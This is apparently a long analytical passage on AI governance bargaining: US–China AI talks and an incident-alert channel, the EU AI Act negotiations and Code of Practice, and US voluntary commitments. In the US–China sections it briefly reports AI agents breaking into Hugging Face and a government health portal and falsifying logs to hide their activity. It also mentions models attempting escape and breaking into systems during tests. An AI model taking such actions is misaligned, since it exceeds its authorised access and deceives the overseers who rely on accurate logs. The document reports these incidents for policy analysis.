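American negotiators present the United States as ahead in AI. Trump says it leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Yet in June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. These statements can all be true if the lead is large but fragile. They also suit different audiences, since a negotiator can stress the lead when seeking good terms and the danger of losing it when asking Congress to protect it.

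Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution believes Trump's confidence has made the talks easier by giving him "more leeway" to approve them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees an obstacle on the Chinese side. According to VOA, he told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

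The two observations are consistent. A leader who feels secure can talk at little risk, but gains little from accepting limits. A follower who expects to catch up would rather negotiate limits later, when its alternative to an agreement has improved. Both can therefore favour talks in November but oppose a treaty that month. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, so no equal split could satisfy both.

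American companies also complain that Chinese developers copy their models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained a model on the answers of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in February 2026. If the accusations are true, Chinese developers can make up part of their disadvantage without more chips. Beijing could in principle offer to stop the copying as a concession, but Washington would find the promise hard to check because the copying can run through many accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

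### Whether the two sides traded AI for anything

The United States and China were bargaining over chips and minerals before they took up AI risk. In late September 2025 the United States extended its limits on semiconductor exports to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and missiles. China dominates their production. According to Euro2day's *Η Κίνα είναι πλέον ισότιμος ανταγωνιστής των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek version of a *Financial Times* article, China's controls pushed Washington to seek a truce. The two sides suspended their new export restrictions for a year.

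The United States and China each agreed to lift or delay measures it had used against the other. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chip makers. In return, the United States delayed its rule on subsidiaries until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. AI chips were part of the dispute, but neither side offered a promise about AI safety as part of the exchange.

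Besides a delay, Xi wanted easier access to advanced AI chips, which the Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025) names as his other big trade demand at the time. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, objected that such access would help the Chinese army. Trump had already eased the export controls in August 2025, on condition that Nvidia pay the Treasury 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales to China. Matthew Pottinger, who advised Trump on China in his first term, complained that this risked giving up a strategic advantage for money. It was also an odd use of leverage, because the payment came from an American company and China conceded nothing in return.

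By November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model. Bessent said that few Chinese orders had come in as China tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As in the earlier testing example, chips can rescue a deal only if the buyer values them enough, so if Beijing doesn't want H200s, offering more of them will gain the US very little. But Beijing would also have a reason to look uninterested in H200s if it wanted better chips, so the low number of orders doesn't show what it would concede for an unrestricted supply.

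The AI dialogue may itself have been part of such a bargain. He Lifeng and Bessent handled both trade and AI in New York, and China listed the AI dialogue in an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a trade council. Bessent said the governments would extend the trade truce by two months, into January.

But two items being on the same agenda does not show that one was traded for the other. The best available evidence is what happened to chip controls after September. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. That is hard to reconcile with a US promise to loosen controls in return for the AI dialogue. If Beijing had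 made the dialogue depend on chips, the new rules also gave it a good reason to cancel the AI discussion in Shenzhen, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump.

The division of labour in Washington is another reason to doubt a trade. Bessent led the AI talks, but he said in May that he knew nothing about the H200 approvals and that such decisions were up to the Commerce Department. He later voiced disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though by November he was playing down the disagreement. A negotiator can't easily offer chips that another department controls unless the president overrules both departments.

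The public evidence suggests that the two governments announced the AI agreement alongside the trade agreements and did not exchange one for the other, though a private understanding is possible. There may also be a weaker link, because leaders who want a trade truce to survive have reason to make friendly announcements on other subjects. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) describes the truce as fragile and reports that the American trade negotiator was still pressing China on rare earths in November. If the truce lapses in January, the AI dialogue is probably separate from it if the dialogue continues, and probably depended on it if the dialogue stops too.

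### Why a channel is easier than a limit

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an AI system from one country accidentally damages something important in the other and the victim mistakes the accident for an attack. If each country loses 20 units in the resulting quarrel, its expected loss is 1 unit a year. A communication channel that prevented half of these quarrels would reduce that loss by 0.5 units. If running the channel used 0.1 units a year from each country, both would still gain 0.4 units a year.

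The alert channel is a small gain, but it faces almost no obstacles. Both countries can keep training models as fast as before, so it does not change who is likely to win the race. It also gives neither side much reason to cheat, because a government that fails to send an alert mostly just loses the benefit of sending it. Secretly racing during a pause, by contrast, may give a government a decisive lead.

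The channel also does not require inspectors in data centres, whereas a limit on training would, with all the difficulties of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 made the benefit easy to imagine. Nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

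A message alone might not convince anyone, since an attacker could also claim to have had an accident. Suppose the victim at first thinks accident and attack are equally likely. If an attacker would send the same alert every time, the victim still puts the chance of an accident at 50 per cent after receiving it. But an attacker would seldom want to send an alert that comes before the victim has noticed anything and contains enough detail to shut the intruder out. If a government always sends such an alert after an accident but only one time in five during an attack, the victim can raise its estimate to 83 per cent. An early, useful alert is therefore much stronger evidence of an accident than one sent after the victim has complained.

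### What the channel still needs

A government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that such requirements may not be enough, because agents that falsify logs can keep a company from learning of an incident for a time. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes.

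A channel for discussing AI also works only if someone answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run through senior politicians could fail in the same way, because a government angry about an incident may refuse to talk when the other side has something to explain. Routine weekly messages between technicians would be harder to cut off, though their governments could still order them to stop.

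The two sides must then agree on a *notification threshold*, meaning how serious an incident has to be before a government reports it. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but might not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

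A low threshold brings more warnings, but each one also reveals information. An honest account of how an agent escaped may show what the model can do, which defences it got past and how closely the company was monitoring it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Secrecy also affects which incidents a government would report. Suppose that an alert always prevents a misunderstanding that would do 20 units of harm, but reveals secrets whose loss does 1 unit. A government should send the alert only if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the other side would notice the incident and misread it. An intrusion into a foreign power grid would easily meet that threshold, but a model's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory would not, because no foreigner would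 find out about it. Yet such near misses may be the most useful warnings for another country's developers. A channel that relies on self-interest will therefore be better at preventing misunderstandings than at helping either side learn how accidents happen.

The parties could reveal less by agreeing on a short report form. It might list the affected system, the time and the action that would stop the damage, and leave out the model's design and training. That would be enough to defend a power grid, for example, but not to learn why the model attacked it.

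### Why neither government accepts a slowdown

Trump mainly objects that guardrails could make the United States lose its lead. He told a reporter after Shenzhen that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He said at a press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent's argument is partly about defence. He blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

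Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". That condition would rule out most forms of verified slowdown, because someone outside each government would have to help decide whether it was complying. A bilateral deal with national inspectors might avoid this problem, though Kratsios would probably object on other grounds.

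In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government claimed that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral pressure to hold others back. On this view, the United States has already imposed a slowdown on China through export controls. A joint pause would look little better to Beijing if it left the United States with several times as much computing power as China. China's stated position is an objection to limits that preserve an American lead, and it leaves open what China would do if it were level or ahead.

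Washington fears that a slowdown would end its lead, while Beijing has reason to fear that it would make the lead permanent. Both fears can be reasonable, because a pause might preserve the American lead for a while if both sides complied, but could erase it if China secretly cheated. Stronger verification would help with the American fear but would do nothing about the Chinese one. To address China's fear, the United States would probably have to offer something that narrowed the gap, such as chips, which is the concession its own policy most clearly rules out.

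### First step or ceiling

Analysts disagree about whether anything more will follow. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, although he values the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but believes a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

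All three expect little progress soon, and they differ mainly over whether small agreements make larger ones easier. A working channel would give officials practice in handling each other's reports, and perhaps some evidence about whether those reports are honest. But it would not change what either side gains from winning the race, and that gain is the main obstacle to a limit.

The record partly supports McGuire. The 2024 Geneva meeting also looked like a first step, but the statement on nuclear weapons that followed did not lead to a limit on AI. However, the 2026 talks involve more senior officials and are more frequent, and a fourth Trump–Xi meeting is planned for December in Miami. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests a modest standard for progress, in which each country explains how it sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

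Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the next round take up the harder subject of what developers must do before they release a system. Dialogue on that subject would start to affect the AI race. Bessent's planned exchange on testing is related, but exchanging test methods is much easier than agreeing to delay the release of a model that fails a test.

### Three agreements and the five questions

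The nuclear statement, the September agreement and the understanding in Shenzhen can now be set against the five questions:

| | Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Human role in military decisions (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Each keeps its own nuclear policy | Ordinary diplomatic contact after an accident | Each army sets its own rules |
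| What they traded | The same promise from each | The same access for each | The same promise from each, in Bessent's account |
| Whose approval it needs | The leaders | The leaders, then whoever can make companies report | The leaders, then the armed forces |
| How to check it | No agreed inspections | Only if an unreported incident comes to light | No published means, and no agreed text |
| Conduct changed | None that outsiders can see | New talks, but no public sign of a working channel | None that outsiders can see |

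The nuclear promise required very little change from the United States. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the agreement therefore had almost no depth on the American side. China publishes much less about its nuclear command, so China's promise may have been worth more.

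The understanding on military decisions could require more, because armies have many more uses for AI than launching nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before Bessent described the understanding, and nothing he said suggests they will change. The plans may be compatible with the version about major operations but less compatible with the version about "any military decisions".

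The channel will be hard to judge even if it works. If no alert becomes public for a year, there may have been no serious incident, the governments may have handled several in secret, or one of them may have failed to report an incident. Regular test messages would at least show that someone is monitoring the channel, and the two governments could announce these tests without revealing anything about their models.

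## How the European Union reached binding rules

The European Union already had an AI law with fines while the United States and China were still agreeing to talk. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, after more than three years of negotiation, and applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of the bargaining was among Europeans, though American companies and the US government tried to influence it from outside.

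### Needing approval at home

A government that makes a deal abroad usually has to win approval for it at home as well. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a *two-level game*. Negotiators first reach a tentative deal, and each then has to get the same text past those who can block it at home, such as legislators, ministries or a powerful industry. Putnam called all the deals that would pass at home the *win-set*. A deal has to lie in both sides' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

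But a small win-set can get a negotiator better terms. In the earlier testing example, A gains 8 − *t* and B gains *t* − 3 from *t* months of testing, and the Nash solution of 5½ months gives each of them 2.5. If A's parliament will reject anything longer than 4 months, the bargaining range shrinks from 3–8 months to 3–4. The Nash solution moves to 4 months, which raises A's gain from 2.5 to 4 and cuts B's to 1. If the parliament would accept no more than 2 months, however, there would be no deal.

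A government has a reason to exaggerate how strict its parliament is, but sometimes the constraint is obvious. In the talks on the Panama Canal, American negotiators kept reminding Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Negotiators sometimes break promises they meant to keep because they can't get them approved, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*. The other side may therefore care less about a negotiator's honesty than about whether she can get the votes.

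Divisions at home can also make a deal possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that a faction inside each government already wanted the policy its country agreed to, but had been too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure.

### How a trilogue works

After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each decide how they would change it. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in a *trilogue* to agree on a single text. The country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency speaks for the member states. Parliament sends its rapporteurs, who are the members leading its work on that law. The Commission officially mediates. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the draft agreement.

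The Council normally approves the result if 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote in favour. Opponents need at least four states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population to block a law.

### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as policing, work and education, and left most AI alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

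ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Council adopted its position days later. The Council wanted some of the high-risk duties to cover general-purpose AI but left the difficult details to the Commission. Parliament went further, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In March 2023 Parliament's rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless uses. By June Parliament had settled on separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

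Here are the opening positions and the eventual deal, together with those on facial recognition, which the same negotiators had to settle:

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No separate duties | Some high-risk duties, details left for later | Duties for every foundation model, more for those that generate content | Light duties for all, heavier ones for the most powerful |
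| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions for police | Ban with limited exceptions |

In the autumn of 2023 the Spanish presidency was making progress on a graduated scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023). Then, on 10 November, France, Germany and other large member states asked for it to be withdrawn. Parliament's team walked out because the Spanish had no clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of Parliament, said the following week that as they left the room he would have put the law's chances at 10 per cent at most (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Putnam's theory explains the walkout well, because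 the Spanish could no longer show they could deliver the Council's votes and Parliament might have made concessions to them for nothing.

France, Germany and Italy soon set out their alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish technical sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The three governments also wanted some leeway for companies on sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Under their proposal, the law would apply to systems and their uses, so it would cover ChatGPT, for example, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

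Fortune (2023) traced the paper to two start-ups. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O, who had helped found Mistral, was leading the lobbying for it. President Macron also openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral (*Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024).

The three governments reasonably argued that compliance costs weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google, and that a successful European developer would make the continent less dependent on American models. But a law that regulated only the uses of AI would have made small companies responsible for risks in models they had not built and often couldn't inspect. Parliament was united against exempting the most powerful AI and leaving the burden on smaller firms.

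The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The final session began on 6 December. It lasted 37 hours, according to Commissioner Thierry Breton's statement *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). Negotiators spent roughly the first 22 hours on models.

Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, try to provoke harmful outputs (red teaming), reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

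The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. A provider can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the presumption. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

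A compute threshold appeals to negotiators because a company knows how much compute it has used before it releases a model, and the parties can bargain over a single number. In late 2023 the threshold probably covered the largest American models but not those of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Compute is a rough measure of danger, however, because algorithms keep improving.

The deal also used codes, the central idea of the three governments' paper, to fill in the details, but it backed them with a binding law.

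### Take it or leave it

The Council still had to approve the text. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, so they could have blocked it with the support of one more member state.

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and told member states to accept the text unchanged or reject it, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv. An amendment would have reopened the deal with Parliament. France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opponents to win changes. But the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated in his own coalition and gave way. Without Germany, France and Italy had only 28 per cent of the EU's population, too little to block the text. Italy also had no leading start-up to defend and did not want a dispute over AI while it chaired the G7.

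The French government was divided too. Its economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders, and the interior ministry was happy with the concessions to the police. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text. France attached conditions, including a request to review the threshold for systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46.

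The three governments' hard line won them a concession while the text was still being negotiated, since the heavier duties in the deal apply to far fewer models than Parliament had proposed. It stopped working once the choice was between this Act and no Act, because most of the other governments, and part of the French government, preferred this Act.

### Police exceptions as currency

The Commission wanted to ban live facial recognition by police in public places except to find victims, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate people suspected of serious crimes. The Council widened these exceptions while France was planning security for the Paris Olympics (IAPP, *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*). Parliament removed them, and Tudorache defended this on privacy grounds (Euronews, 2023).

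Parliament's position also came from a trade. Its conservatives opposed a ban on identifying people from recorded footage. According to Bird & Bird's *Committees to vote on Compromise Amendments*, that ban reportedly survived because its supporters dropped a ban on AI that monitors private communications.

In the trilogue, Parliament considered allowing some live recognition in return for concessions on other parts of the law (Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). The press reported a breakthrough in early November, but the two sides still disagreed strongly about policing when the December session recessed. They finally agreed on a ban with a few exceptions and safeguards.

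No public record shows which concessions were traded for which. The clearest link between the police exceptions and the rules on models is within the French government. The exceptions gave one ministry a reason to accept the law, even though another ministry opposed its rules on models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states model developers' duties in general terms. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to turn these duties into a *Code of Practice*, which they published in July 2025. About a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment during the drafting, and model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

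Early drafts of the Code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. From the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Other threats to fundamental rights moved to a list for developers to consider. The drafters also kept a role for independent outside evaluators, but under the final Code a developer doesn't need one if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is similar to one already judged safe.

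The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers must still follow the underlying law. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a developer to sign or to comply with the three chapters another way. A company that doesn't sign therefore has to prove its compliance by itself.

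Suppose that following the Code costs a company 4. Using its own methods would cost 2, plus an even chance of a dispute with the AI Office costing another 6, for an average of 5, so the company signs. If one chapter conflicted with its business and raised the cost of signing to 7, it would not sign.

The AI Office tried to make signing the Code attractive. It promised to work closely with developers during the first year, particularly signatories (EUbusiness). Signatories could also expect simpler supervision, because officials would check their compliance against the Code instead of assessing a method each company had devised itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed, though they may have found the Code attractive only compared with the consequences of refusing.

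Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If it did go beyond the Act, refusing spared Meta the extra duties, though Meta still had to show the AI Office that it met the Act's own requirements. The Code's safety chapter may also have suited Meta badly because Meta let anyone download its leading models at the time, and a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

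Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It called other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright terms an overreach. Letting companies sign chapters separately secured a partial signature that a single package might have lost, but it also let xAI avoid the terms it objected to most.

### Reopening the deal

The duties on high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One of its reasons was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

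Parliament and the Council accepted the new dates early on, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Talks still collapsed in late April 2026. The centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. Several member states, the centre-left and the coalition partner of German chancellor Friedrich Merz opposed this (The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026)).

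If the talks had failed for good, the original deadline of 2 August would have applied. According to The Next Web (2026), a delay needed a deal, a vote in Parliament, the Council's endorsement and official publication before that date. This default seems to favour those who wanted to keep the Act as it was, including the more than 40 organisations that had urged Parliament not to weaken its protections. But companies that expect a delay have less reason to prepare, and the deadline is harder to insist on when they are unprepared. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

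| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

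The supporters of delay gave up little. They accepted a new ban, but few politicians would have defended the systems it covers, especially after X's chatbot Grok produced the kind of images the ban targets and the Commission opened an investigation in January. They did not get all regulated products removed from the Act, since the new dates still cover AI in such products.

The episode shows a weakness in laws that take effect in stages. Whoever loses the first negotiation can try again before the duties begin, when no regulator has found a breach and few companies have spent money that a change in the law would waste. The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

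### What the Commission can now do

For that first year the Commission had to rely largely on goodwill. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials in 2026, for example, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pointed out that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, provide access to their models (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

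Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines for model providers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

Mätzler says the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the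 AI Office. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers about it are inadequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. One likely difficulty is that its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, while the break-ins happened during testing. In 2023, Microsoft had asked for the law to exempt models that were not on the market.

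As of early December 2026, the Commission's only known enforcement against model developers was asking them questions. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what companies tell it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

### Capture or expertise

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies captured the negotiations. It counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and 1 with academics. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when the rapporteurs proposed to treat chatbots as high-risk.

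The group also obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government. Meta had sent member states a 134-page copy of the negotiators' four-column document, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. The US government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

Defenders of these contacts can argue that legislators needed the companies' knowledge. A developer knows what its tests cost, which dangers it can measure and which records it keeps. The Commission wrote its proposal before most officials had used a chatbot, and even in 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. Some meetings did inform legislators, such as when OpenAI showed members of Parliament what ChatGPT could do. Counting meetings also measures access, and is weak evidence of whether the meetings changed anyone's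 mind.

The need for information can't justify everything the companies asked for. Officials could have learned about test costs without a rewrite of dozens of articles. A company that knows more than its regulator also has an interest in remaining the only source of information, so there is good reason to be suspicious when it asks to remove outside experts.

The final law is better evidence of the companies' influence than their requests are. Google and Microsoft wanted to drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material and to limit transparency rules to images, audio and video. They lost on both, since developers must publish summaries of their training material and ensure that users know when they are talking to a chatbot. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat, presumably because leaving such a large market was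 a poor alternative. But the heavier duties apply to only a few models, and the requirement for outside evaluation is in a voluntary code and has exceptions.

Corporate Europe Observatory claimed in November 2023, before the final deal, that the companies had largely succeeded. That claim looks too strong for the Act that followed. Lobbying probably narrowed the law, but nobody can say by how much, because France and Germany had their own industrial reasons for wanting the same changes. Secrecy makes the question harder to settle, and the European Ombudsman has asked Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents without waiting for requests.

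### The five questions applied to Europe

| | AI Act's rules on models | Code of Practice | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | No EU rules on models, and possibly 27 national ones | Proving compliance another way | The original deadlines |
| What they traded | Binding duties, in return for a high threshold and details left to a code | Detailed commitments, in return for simpler supervision | More time for high-risk AI, alongside a new ban |
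| Whose approval it needed | Parliament and a qualified majority of member states | Each company that signed | Parliament and a qualified majority of member states |
| How to check it | Documents, evaluations and information requests | The same, with the Code as the yardstick | The dates are public |
| Conduct changed | More disclosure by some developers | Little that outsiders can separate from earlier safety policies | Probably later preparation by companies |

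The EU did better on verification than the United States and China have, because it gave a regulator the right to demand evidence. The effect of its rules on companies' conduct is less certain. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that developers largely fell short of Parliament's draft requirements and rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing power, so the transparency duties required a real change. More than 30 companies had still not made that change a year after the duties began.

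The safety duties may have less depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense. Several of the largest developers had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, and some had published policies before that. For them, the Code mostly allowed a regulator to inspect existing promises. That could matter a good deal if a company wanted to abandon its policy under competitive pressure, but the AI Office has not yet faced such a case.

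## How the US government and AI companies have bargained

The European Commission already had a binding law to back its Code of Practice when it offered the code to companies. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so what companies promise the White House depends on the laws they expect to face if they refuse.

Legal scholars call this *bargaining in the shadow of the law*. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser popularized the phrase in a 1979 article on divorce, which described how couples settle privately on terms that reflect what a court would probably order. A voluntary deal is worth as much to a company as the regulation or liability it prevents would have cost.

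Suppose a proposed law would cost a company 10 units, and the company could stop it by making promises. If the law has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the company should spend at most 1 unit on keeping those promises. If the chance is 60 per cent, it should spend at most 6. Suppose also that the government values the law at 10 units, and values each unit the company spends on voluntary measures at 1.2 because they start at once. It would then accept promises that cost the company at least 0.83 units in the first case and at least 5 in the second. A deal is possible in both cases, but the second would be about six times as large. A government that rules out regulation should therefore expect companies to promise little.

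Promises rarely guarantee that a law won't pass. If they only cut its chance of passing from 60 to 40 per cent, they are worth at most 2 to the company. They also have a commitment problem, because the company has less reason to keep them once legislators drop the bill.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to

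- test models for dangers, using outsiders as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' capabilities and limits
- study risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so they applied to none of the products the companies were then selling.

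In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of whether the companies kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

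The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had had only five months to meet them, came last with 13. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

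These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its models well but doesn't disclose how scores zero. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

The scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues say the market clearly rewards that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. A company that commits to what it already does has conceded little by the test of depth that Downs and colleagues propose.

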